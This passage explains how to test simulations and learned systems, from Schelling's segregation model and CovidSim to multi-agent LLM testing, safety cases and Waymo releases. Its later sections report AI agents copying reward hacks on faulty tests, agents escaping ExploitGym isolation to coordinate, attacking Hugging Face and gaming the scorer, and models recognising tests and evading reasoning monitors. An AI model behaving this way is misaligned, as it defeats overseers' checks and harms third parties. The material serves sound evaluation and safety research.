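A simpler approach changes one setting and holds the rest fixed, which can mislead when settings interact. Boke and colleagues gave people much larger neighbourhoods, with a radius of ten cells, and looked for the value of τ at which segregation first appears. As the grid filled up, this value rose from about 0.35 to 0.4 when people searched for a new home at random across the city, but fell from about 0.45 to 0.4 when they took the nearest suitable home. A tester who tried only one search rule and assumed the other behaved the same way would be wrong about the direction in which crowding moves the value.

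Boke and colleagues mapped the outcomes of 54 versions of the rules. In 14, segregation appeared at one threshold and remained at all higher values of τ. In 20, it appeared at one threshold and vanished at a second, usually between 0.5 and 0.8. Ten showed no segregation at any value of τ, and the behaviour of the last ten depended on how far people searched. To find such thresholds, a tester can first try widely spaced values of τ over the whole range, since stopping at 0.5 would miss the second threshold. The tester can then add more values wherever S changes sharply or varies a lot between runs.

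Segregation vanished at high thresholds for two opposite reasons. In some versions, people moved only to homes that fully satisfied them. Each person had about 157 neighbours, and only about one random neighbourhood of that size in three million is at least 70% blue, so hardly anyone found a home to move to. In other versions, people moved to any empty cell, so everyone kept moving and no district could form. S was close to 0 in both cases. When Boke and colleagues let people move to homes that were better but still not good enough, the second threshold disappeared.

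A model's size and starting layout can also affect its results. Schelling saw his coins gather into a few large blocks on an 8 × 8 board. *Schelling's Segregation Model* (2007) repeated the experiment on a 100 × 100 grid and found only local clusters, so the large blocks were a product of the small board. As with swarms of robots, a result at one size may not hold at another. *Space Matters* (2018) varied the layout of the city and found that both Schelling's model and Sugarscape were sensitive to it.

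Statistical model checking turns repeated runs into a test of a precise claim. In the temporal logic used for robots, F₍₀,₁₀₀₎(S ≥ 0.5) means that S reaches 0.5 at some moment in the first 100 rounds. The tester might want to know whether this happens in at least 90% of runs. Exact model checking would need an equation for every state, and a 100 × 100 grid has 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. The statistical version just runs the model, marks each run true or false, and takes the proportion that are true. To be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

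n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 runs. A margin of 1 point takes 18,445.

If the tester only needs a yes or no, a sequential test is usually quicker. Suppose the test must distinguish a probability of at least 0.92 from one of at most 0.88, with a 5% chance of error either way. It tracks how likely the results are at a probability of 0.88, divided by how likely they are at 0.92. This ratio starts at 1. Each true run multiplies it by 0.88/0.92, and each false run multiplies it by 0.12/0.08. The test stops when the ratio reaches 19 or 1/19, which takes 67 runs if every run comes out true. The 5% error rate covers only the sampling of the model, not whether real cities behave like the model.

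### Comparing the model with people

Researchers can validate a model's individual agents, its overall outcome, or both. For Schelling's model, a researcher could ask residents which neighbourhoods they would leave, check the answers against records of actual moves, and then compare the simulated city with a census.

Siebers, Aickelin and colleagues (2010), in *Simulating Customer Experience and Word-Of-Mouth in Retail*, modelled shop departments after observing staff and customers in two stores for four weeks and interviewing 40 employees. They then asked experienced staff to correct their conclusions. They describe a two-stage approach from earlier work, which compares individual behaviour with data on individuals, then compares the combined result with records over time. They note that the second stage may allow only a qualitative judgement, because there is often too little data.

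Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the other. A model with accurate preferences could still mispredict a city's segregation if it left out house prices. The more awkward problem is that a model can predict segregation correctly with the wrong preferences. *A unified framework for Schelling's model of segregation* (2011) simulated several versions of the model with very different rules. In all of them, the amount of contact between the two groups fell along the same curve, so matching that curve to a real city would show very little about which rules its residents followed.

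Very different mechanisms can also produce segregation. Barmpalias and colleagues cite models in which people actively prefer mixed neighbourhoods and still end up segregated. Benenson and Hatna cite one in which only one group cares about its neighbours. Discrimination by landlords or lenders could produce the same census map. This matters for policy because some people have used Schelling's model to argue that segregation would persist without discrimination. The model shows that mild preferences could be enough to cause segregation, but it can't show that they are the cause in Chicago.

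Pattern-oriented modelling, which Grimm and colleagues set out for ecology in 2005, tests a model by requiring it to reproduce several different patterns at once. Suppose a wrong model has a 20% chance of matching any one pattern. If the patterns are independent, its chance of matching three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the patterns nearly always occur together, requiring all three reduces that chance much less.

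In Schelling's model, spatial patterns and counts of moves can help distinguish rules that produce similar levels of segregation. Boke and colleagues found that when people take the nearest suitable home, they form long, finger-like districts with the empty homes inside them. When people search the whole city, they form compact districts with empty homes spread evenly, at least at moderate thresholds. A map of vacancies would therefore help to distinguish the two rules. Counting moves would distinguish a city where people have stopped moving from one where everybody keeps moving. Benenson and Hatna found another pattern with groups of unequal size. Over a wide range of thresholds, part of the majority lives apart while the rest stays mixed with the minority.

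A correct prediction about data the modellers haven't used is even stronger evidence, because they can't have adjusted the model to fit it. They could fit the model to one census or city and predict the next census or another city. The prediction should be more accurate than one from a simple method. Segregation changes slowly, so a forecast of no change may be accurate to within a few points, and a model that only matches it adds nothing. Predictions are most informative when conditions change, for example after a new housing law, because a model with the wrong causes is most likely to fail then.

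### Fitting the unknown settings

Nobody can observe τ directly, so modellers usually estimate it by finding values that make the output resemble the data. In the method of simulated moments, they choose a few summary numbers, called moments, and look for the settings θ that minimise

J(θ) = (m − m̄(θ))ᵀ W (m − m̄(θ))

Here m is the list of moments in the data, m̄(θ) is their average over many simulated runs, and W gives more weight to the moments estimated most precisely from the data. With a single moment, this is the squared difference between the real S and the simulated one.

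Bayesian methods give a range of plausible settings instead of one best fit. They normally need the likelihood, which is the probability that the model would produce exactly the observed data, and nobody can calculate that for most agent-based models. Approximate Bayesian computation avoids it:

1. Draw a value of τ from the range considered plausible beforehand.
2. Run the model and calculate S.
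3. Keep τ if the simulated S is within a tolerance ε of the real one, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat many times. The values kept show which settings are consistent with the data.

A small ε gives a better approximation but discards nearly every run, while a large ε keeps so many runs that the result mostly reflects the starting assumptions.

Neither method can recover information that the chosen summaries don't contain, which is known as the identification problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city has S = 0.60, and the model reaches 0.60 with τ = 0.37 if people search everywhere and with τ = 0.47 if they take the nearest suitable home. Simulated moments might select either combination of τ and search rule as the best fit, depending on where the parameter search began. The Bayesian method would keep both, which reveals the ambiguity. Data on how far people move would help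 distinguish the two combinations, but more runs wouldn't.

A threshold can also make τ hard to estimate. If the model stays mixed for every τ below 0.3, then an integrated city shows only that τ is below 0.3. Its residents might not care at all about their neighbours, or they might be close to the point at which the city would start to separate. Both possibilities fit the data equally well, but a policy that slightly raised τ could cause the city to separate in the second case and have no effect in the first.

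### CovidSim

These problems became a public controversy in 2020. CovidSim, from Imperial College London, simulates individual people in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. On 16 March, a report based on it estimated about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody took action against COVID-19. The report influenced the British government's decision to impose a lockdown. The code wasn't public at the time. When the team released a tidied version some weeks later, programmers criticised its quality and found that two runs with the same random seed could give different results.

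That fault makes a program hard to debug, but it matters less for an average over many seeds if the differences are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, then reran the released code and reproduced the report's main results, which established that the published figures came from the model with the stated inputs. Eglen ran the team's own code, so this wasn't a replication by Wilensky and Rand's definition, and an error in the code's logic would have reappeared in his results.

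In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling and colleagues (2021) found that CovidSim's predictions were strongly sensitive to 19 of its 940 parameters. Among the most important were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and how far social distancing reduced contacts. The relative uncertainty in the predicted deaths could be about three times that in the inputs. Researchers knew several of these parameters only roughly in March 2020, so a single figure for deaths gave a false impression of precision, even if the program reproduced it reliably.

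None of this shows how accurate the forecast was. The figure of 510,000 deaths assumed that neither the government nor the public would respond, and both did, so it can't be checked against the actual number of deaths. Forecasts for scenarios with restrictions are easier to compare with events. But an error in one could come from the model's assumptions about the biology, people's behaviour or the timing of the measures, and the total number of deaths can't show which was wrong.

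### Populations simulated with language models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly replaced hand-written rules with language models. The modeller describes a person to the language model, in a few lines or a long interview, and asks what that person would do. This removes the need to invent a rule like Schelling's threshold, which anyone can read, but nobody can fully inspect the network that replaces it.

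Evidence that language models can simulate specific individuals is mixed. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then simulated each person. The simulations matched the real people's answers to a standard social survey 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing those answers.

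A larger set of tests in 2025 was less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues) reports 19 new studies run on both real people and simulated copies built from their earlier answers. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person and their copy was only about 0.2. The two findings are compatible. If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, a simulation that always gives that answer will be right 80% of the time without predicting any of the differences between people.

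The copies also varied less than the real people. For an agent-based model, this may be a worse fault than a wrong average. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will join if one person is rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter now needs two, the riot stops at one person, although the average threshold has risen by only 0.01. And if all 100 people had the average threshold, nobody would riot. A simulated population could therefore match every average in a survey and still get the collective outcome wrong.

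Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, argue that language models may have made validation harder. Agent-based models were already hard to connect to data, and using language models as agents adds opacity, bias and sensitivity to wording. They found that many studies relied on whether the simulated behaviour seemed believable, which is a poor test for a system trained to produce believable text. Schelling's work on segregation is also probably in a language model's training data, so a simulated town might segregate because the model is reproducing his result rather than because of how the inhabitants interact.

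Defenders reply that these faults are measurable and that some uses don't need each simulated person to be accurate. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and just as strongly for studies that weren't public when the model was trained, so memorization can't explain the result. Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, think researchers can solve the lack of variety, the bias and the tendency to please. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration. *SimBench*, a 2025 benchmark, found that larger models were better at reproducing the spread of human answers, although the best scored only about 41 out of 100. Stronger models have since replaced the ones used in all these tests,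 so the scores are probably out of date.

The replies are more convincing for surveys than for societies. Predicting the average effect of a message on people who answer alone does not test what happens when thousands of simulated people respond to each other, because small errors can build up as each person reacts to the last. Simulated road users have the same problem. The most direct check would be to record how a real group behaves over several weeks after the language model's training data ends, then compare the whole course of events with many simulated runs. The modellers would also need to keep a fixed copy of the language model, because a result that depends on a company's current model can't be repeated once the company replaces it.

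## Can tests predict how groups of language-model agents behave?

Groups of language-model agents also do real work, and their testers need to predict how well a group will do its job and what harm it might cause.

Developers train a language model to predict text, then usually train it further, partly by RL, to complete tasks. The resulting agent is a policy, like the walker's network. Its observation is the text it has received so far, and its action is the text it produces, which may include commands to software tools that edit files or send payments.

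Language-model agents are harder to test than the walker. Fifteen numbers specify the walker's terrain, but an agent's starting situation can include any request and the contents of any file it can open. A bad research report is also harder to define than a fall. Finally, the walker's network can't distinguish a test from ordinary use, while a language model can often detect a test from the wording of the task and may then behave differently.

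### Succeeding every time

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their results vary from run to run. If a booking agent has a 90% chance of getting each request right, independently of the others, its chance of getting eight in a row right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. It would therefore make at least one mistake in most batches of eight.

Real runs aren't independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 90% of its tasks and always fails at the rest. Its average success rate is still 90%, but it passes all eight of eight runs on 90% of the tasks. If it always succeeds at half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the other half, its average is the same, but it passes all eight runs on only 58% of the tasks. Testers therefore need to repeat each task and count how many tasks succeed every time. Runs can also fail together, for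 example when a search service breaks down or a company updates the model, and repeating a test 20 times in one afternoon won't reveal that risk.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, ran 12 groups of three to six agents at least 20 times each on jobs such as analysing companies, planning trips and answering questions. MAESTRO records every message, tool call, delay and cost, then measures the share of agent-to-agent links that two runs have in common. It also finds the longest series of calls that occurs in the same order in both runs and divides its length by that of the longer run.

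Suppose a planner calls a searcher, then a writer, then a checker, and in a second run it calls the writer before the searcher. The first measure, which compares the links between agents, is 1 because the links are identical. The second, which compares the order of calls, is 0.67 because only two of the three calls can be matched in order. Across the 12 groups, the first measure averaged 0.86 and the second 0.65. A recording of one run is therefore a good guide to which agents will communicate, but a weaker guide to the order. The exception was a travel-planning group that scored 1 on both measures, whose agents always communicated in a fixed order.

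Three of the groups answered the same questions using different designs. A design specialised for looking up information averaged 70.6% accuracy, while one that made a plan and kept revising it averaged 48.3%. The middle half of the second design's runs took anywhere from 31 to 357 seconds. These averages are compatible with very different levels of reliability. A group averaging 70.6% could answer as few as 6% of the questions correctly eight times in a row, if all questions were equally hard, or as many as 71%, if each question always had the same result. The experiments used inexpensive models such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, so newer models would probably score higher.

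In about three-quarters of the failures, the group finished normally, with no error message, but gave an incomplete or wrong answer. A tester who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed these failures.

Some failures came from how agents interacted. In the design that revised its plans, one agent sometimes found the correct answer, but another kept rejecting it until time ran out. Testing the first agent alone would not have revealed this problem. A language model judging the run only from its text could also mark it as a success, because the text contained the correct answer.

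### Fuzzing a team

MAESTRO records what happens but doesn't search for failures. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer for teams of agents. In one example, four agents work as a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director to make short videos. The director has to make the video and then end the job, but the program's settings don't let any agent speak twice in a row. The director therefore can't end the job, and the team runs in a loop.

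FLARE works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the program's code and its instructions to the agents. It writes down what each agent should do, which tools it may use, the permitted orders of speaking, and when the team should stop.
2. FLARE runs the team on a set of tasks. Between runs it may change an agent's underlying model, how random its output is, or the order in which the agents start.
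3. It measures coverage and favours the kinds of change that have increased it.
4. One language model looks for departures from the written description, and another checks its findings.

Hui and colleagues tested 16 open-source programs of 80 to 550 lines each. Human reviewers agreed with 61 of the 64 parts of the descriptions from step 1. FLARE exercised 96.9% of the permitted speaking orders, compared with 87.4% for the best of three existing fuzzers. It found five crashes and 56 other failures:

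| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent does its own task wrongly | 25 | It analyses homes in Milan when the request was for Rome |
| An agent misuses a tool, or a tool fails | 16 | It writes a program that needs a software package that doesn't exist |
| The team stops too early or doesn't stop | 11 | The video director is stuck in a loop |
| An agent speaks out of order | 4 | It starts before the agent it depends on has finished |

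The existing fuzzers found two to six crashes each and none of the other failures, because they can't check whether an answer is correct. Only the 15 failures in the last two rows concern how the agents work together. Careful tests of single agents might have found many of the other 41.

The coverage figure is less impressive than it looks because the video program permits only one speaking order, so a single complete run gives 100%. Higher coverage also didn't mean more failures. When Gemini 3 Pro replaced GPT-4.1 as the model running FLARE, coverage of speaking orders fell to 90.6% but team failures rose from 56 to 67. Hui and colleagues attribute the rise to Gemini's better interpretation of the logs, so the count depends on the model judging the logs as well as on the programs.

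### How cheating spreads

FLARE looks for departures from a team's intended procedure, but agents can follow that procedure and still pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with a total of 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its tests, so any correct program would fail that test. The agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by making its program return the wrong answer that the test required.

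Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat by a teammate, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work in the record.

A low cheating rate in tests of single agents can badly understate cheating in a group. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If the check accepts that cheat and the other agents see it, nearly all of them may copy it.

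In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that the check would accept code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence. Ordinary tests of single agents could have revealed this part of the problem if they had used the same instructions.

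Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that a rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that passes the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After one warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it didn't.

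The effect varied between models. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record held no cheats and 86% when it held one accepted cheat. With gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the set-up.

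Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and no record marked its work as accepted. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This is weaker evidence of copying than the team experiments, because Vaid chose only the first cheater and other differences between the networks could have affected both groups. The result also depended heavily on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second programming problem despite a planted cheater in each network.

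Testing one agent at a time can still reveal this weakness if the tester shows the agent messages like those its teammates might send. Vaid did this in many of his experiments by giving agents a prepared record instead of a live team. It is hard to know which messages to include. The experiments also don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary work, since Vaid usually planted the first cheat and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

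### Agents that got out of their test

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The AI evaluation organisation METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how ExploitGym calculated its scores, so that they could cheat.

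A small trial could easily have missed this. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a way for the others to communicate. A trial of 100 agents would have a 1% chance of including one, while a run of 30,000 would have a 95% chance. Even if the small trial included one, few others could join it. METR found that a single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within hours.

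Scoring each agent separately would also have given a poor picture of the group. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A tester would have recorded a failed run, although the group had learned something useful. One agent coordinated much of the work, and METR traced assignments back to it in 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs.

Communication between runs also undermines the rule of three and similar statistical formulas, which assume that episodes are independent. If 1,200 agents share their discoveries, their runs are closer to one large trial than to 1,200 small ones. Testers therefore need to check that runs are isolated, for example by placing a harmless marker in one run and looking for it in another.

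The agents involved had usually received tasks that faults in the test had accidentally made impossible. This gave them a reason to look for ways to cheat, whereas an impossible situation in a test of a driving policy mainly wastes time or inflates the crash count. Checking that tasks can be solved is therefore also a safety measure.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts and concentrated on a single week. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

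It's also unclear how much the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's main experiments avoid this problem because he decided which agents saw a cheat.

### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an agent's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Suppose it recognises a share a of its tests, misbehaves at rate r₁ when it recognises a test, and at rate r₂ when it doesn't. The tester measures

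r_test = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₂

If the agent recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others, the measured misbehaviour rate is 1%. In ordinary use, the rate will be 5% if nothing makes the agent suspect a test. If it recognises every test, the rate at which it misbehaves when it doesn't suspect one (r₂) has no effect on the results, and running more tests of the same kind won't help. The situations that matter never appear in the sample, as with the robot tested only on wet floors.

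OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model, reports increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could recognise evaluations. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Those monitors are one of the main ways to detect whether an agent recognises a test, but they can give only a minimum estimate of how often this happens, because an agent may recognise a test without writing that down.

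Outside testers had raised the same problem with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes the evaluation company Apollo as concluding that the model's evaluation awareness meant its low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

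If an agent misbehaves in a test, the test still shows that it is capable of misbehaving, but the measured rate could be wrong in either direction. Agents may behave better when they recognise a test, or worse if they start trying to manipulate its score, as the ExploitGym agents did. In a group, one agent that recognises a test could also tell the others.

### Failures too rare to see

An agent may also have a failure so rare that no practical number of test runs would reveal it. If a billion people each ran an agent once a day, a one-in-a-billion failure would happen about once a day. Random testing would need about three billion runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

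In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a rare output. They adjust the weights of a copy of the language model until the rare output becomes common, then run the copy and correct the estimate for the change. They can make this correction because a language model calculates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes.

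Suppose a harmful output consists of two tokens, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, so it produces the output with probability 0.0002. If the altered copy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, it produces the output 20% of the time. Each occurrence then gets a weight of 0.0002 / 0.2 = 0.001, and the estimate is 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, which matches the original model's probability.

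The main difficulty is that the same failure can usually be worded in many ways. GPT-2 Small, one of the models in the study, chooses each token from 50,257 possibilities, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences. If the copy learns to produce only one harmful wording, it will miss the others, and the estimate will usually be too low. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the copy for diverging too far from the original model, and strengthen the penalty when a few samples begin to dominate the estimate.

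The method was tested on more than 300 events with independent reference values, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the simplest setting, where the events were appearances of particular tokens, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling for the rarest events, even counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not from one in 5 million.

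The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than those that companies deploy as agents. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a signal that guides the copy toward the failure. That signal is easier to design for a particular word than for a long series of actions that ends in a deleted database. Importance weights already vary widely in long episodes, and in a team they would depend on every token that every agent wrote. Each estimate also applies to one fixed prompt, so an estimate for an agent with an empty team record would no longer hold once the record included a teammate's accepted cheat.

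## How does test evidence become a decision to deploy?

The results of the methods described so far depend on conditions such as a fixed prompt, an intruder that never turns, or terrain from a particular program. Before releasing a system, a company has to combine such results and decide whether their conditions will hold in use. Many companies set out this reasoning in a safety case. In *Building a credible case for safety*, Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe a safety case for driverless cars as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company decides that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver.

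A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a robot will hit a person less than once a year in a particular warehouse. The evidence consists of test results, proofs and records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are whatever that reasoning relies on without demonstrating it. Engineers usually break the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test or a proof to support it.

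### A safety case for a warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants to run 20 robots among warehouse staff. A learned policy steers each robot at up to 2 metres per second, and a shield stops the robot when a laser scanner detects a person too close. Part of the safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that detects a person 3.5 metres away stops before contact | Proof | It starts braking within 0.25 seconds, at 2 metres per second squared, and nobody walks faster than 1.6 metres per second |
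| The robots brake that hard on this floor | Field trial | The floor stays as clean and dry as it was in the trial |
| A list of difficult situations doesn't cause a collision | Failure search in a simulator, followed by repairs | The simulated scanner has the same blind spots as the real one |
| The policy steers into a person's path in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters | Rate estimate | The tested encounters have the same mix as real ones |

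In the proof, the robot travels 0.5 metres before it brakes and 1 metre while braking, which takes 1.25 seconds in total. A person walking towards it covers 2 metres in that time. The failure search might show that someone can step out from behind a shelf only 1 metre away. The proof would still be correct, but the company would have to slow the robots near shelves.

Testing alone could hardly support the main claim. If each robot meets people 50 times a day, the fleet has 365,000 encounters a year. By the rule of three, the company would need about 1.1 million encounters without a collision, which would take three years of operation.

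A safety case can support the claim sooner by combining two results. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous move in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, and the shield misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those moves. A collision would then happen in fewer than one in a million encounters, or at most about once every three years. Each result requires only about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The multiplication is valid only if the shield is just as reliable when the policy makes a mistake. If the policy and the shield use the same scanner and dust covers it, they may fail together, and the collision rate could approach 1 in 1,000, or one a day. The conclusion would then be badly wrong even though both test results were correct. A reviewer should therefore ask for tests with a dirty scanner, or for a shield with its own sensor.

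### Operating domains and staged releases

The operating domain is the set of conditions for which the developer has approved the system. For the robot, it might be one building with dry floors. An estimated failure rate applies only inside the domain, so a company with weak evidence about wet floors can exclude them from it.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. In spring 2026, while Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to a letter from NHTSA.

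A company can also release a system in stages. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo limits the risk from new software by introducing it gradually across the fleet, capping the miles the fleet may drive, and dividing those miles among cities based on how well it understands each one. A cap limits the harm even if the risk estimate is wrong. A fault that injures someone every 100,000 miles would cause about one injury in a 100,000-mile stage, but about 50 if the fleet drove 5 million miles before anyone noticed.

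A stopping rule states in advance which results will halt the release. Suppose the previous software had one minor collision per 100,000 miles, and the first stage of the new release lasts 200,000 miles. If the collision rate hasn't changed, the company should expect two collisions. A rule that halts the release after six collisions would give a false alarm in about 1.7% of such stages. But if the new software doubled the collision rate, the rule would halt the release only 21% of the time. A longer stage would detect the problem more reliably but expose more people to it. Serious injuries are usually too rare to appear in a short stage, so testers also need to count warning signs such as near misses and traffic violations.

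Run-time monitoring checks whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. A monitor trained to predict crashes may give too many false alarms, but a rain sensor can easily detect that a car is driving in weather it wasn't approved for. Monitoring helps only if the system has a safe response, such as stopping or calling a remote operator, and if someone acts on what the monitor finds.

### Why a retrained agent needs new tests

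Retraining can change every weight in a policy's network, so the new policy may fail where the old one succeeded, as the walker did after one of its repairs.

An old policy's test result carries over exactly to a new policy only if the new one would take the same action at every step of the recorded episode. If both policies are deterministic, a tester can check this by giving the new policy the recorded observations. If every action matches, the episode would go the same way with the same random seed, and the old result holds. Otherwise, the recording doesn't show what the new policy would face after the first different action. A policy that agreed with the old one on 99% of steps would match all of a 300-step episode only about 5% of the time, if the disagreements were independent. With continuous actions, such as the walker's motor speeds, an exact match on even one step is unlikely.

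The tester can rerun the old tests to check that known faults have not returned, but also needs to search for failures that the old policy did not have.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a change to one part of a system can expose a fault in another. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then classified themselves as blocking a stopped school bus and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Tests of the bus features with the earlier software could not have revealed this problem.

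Waymo found the first known case through monitoring on 22 September, about a week after it had deployed the release widely. It began installing a fix on 5 November. By then, no car had hit anyone, but police had started issuing citations, which eventually totaled 12.

The fix may not have been enough. NHTSA began reviewing it in November 2026 and reported that most of the school-bus incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is separately investigating school-bus incidents in Austin, Texas.

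### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published more than most companies about how it approves a learned system. It trains its driver partly by RL and partly by other methods, such as imitating recorded human driving, so its experience is weaker evidence about releasing RL systems in particular than about releasing learned driving systems in general.

Favarò and colleagues, who work at Waymo, list twelve criteria. These six are the closest to the methods in earlier sections:

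| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | How the car handles dangerous moves by other road users, compared with a reference such as a model of an unimpaired driver watching the road |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, from driving and simulation, compared with human rates |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or delays others |
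| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios, and rates of violations |
| High-severity scenarios | How well the tests cover foreseeable serious crashes, and how often new kinds of scenario still turn up |
| Field safety | Hazards that appear after release, and whether to suspend some or all of the service |

The other six cover hardware and software hazards, cybersecurity, engineering requirements, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, unresolved bugs, and the management of known risks.

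At Waymo, the person responsible for each method writes a report on the proposed release. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a lower mileage cap. Some of the evidence comes from earlier software that Waymo considers similar enough to still be relevant, so someone has to judge how much a change affects the car's behaviour.

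The final judgement on the twelve results is qualitative because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine so many sources of harm into a complete numerical total. They also publish no numerical targets, because they want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore judge whether Waymo is assessing sensible things, but they can't tell how good the results have to be.

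### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95% lower, with about three crashes compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

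This is strong evidence that the fleet has had fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar streets. The fleet has driven well over the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to detect a 20% reduction in injuries. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The human rate includes an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%.

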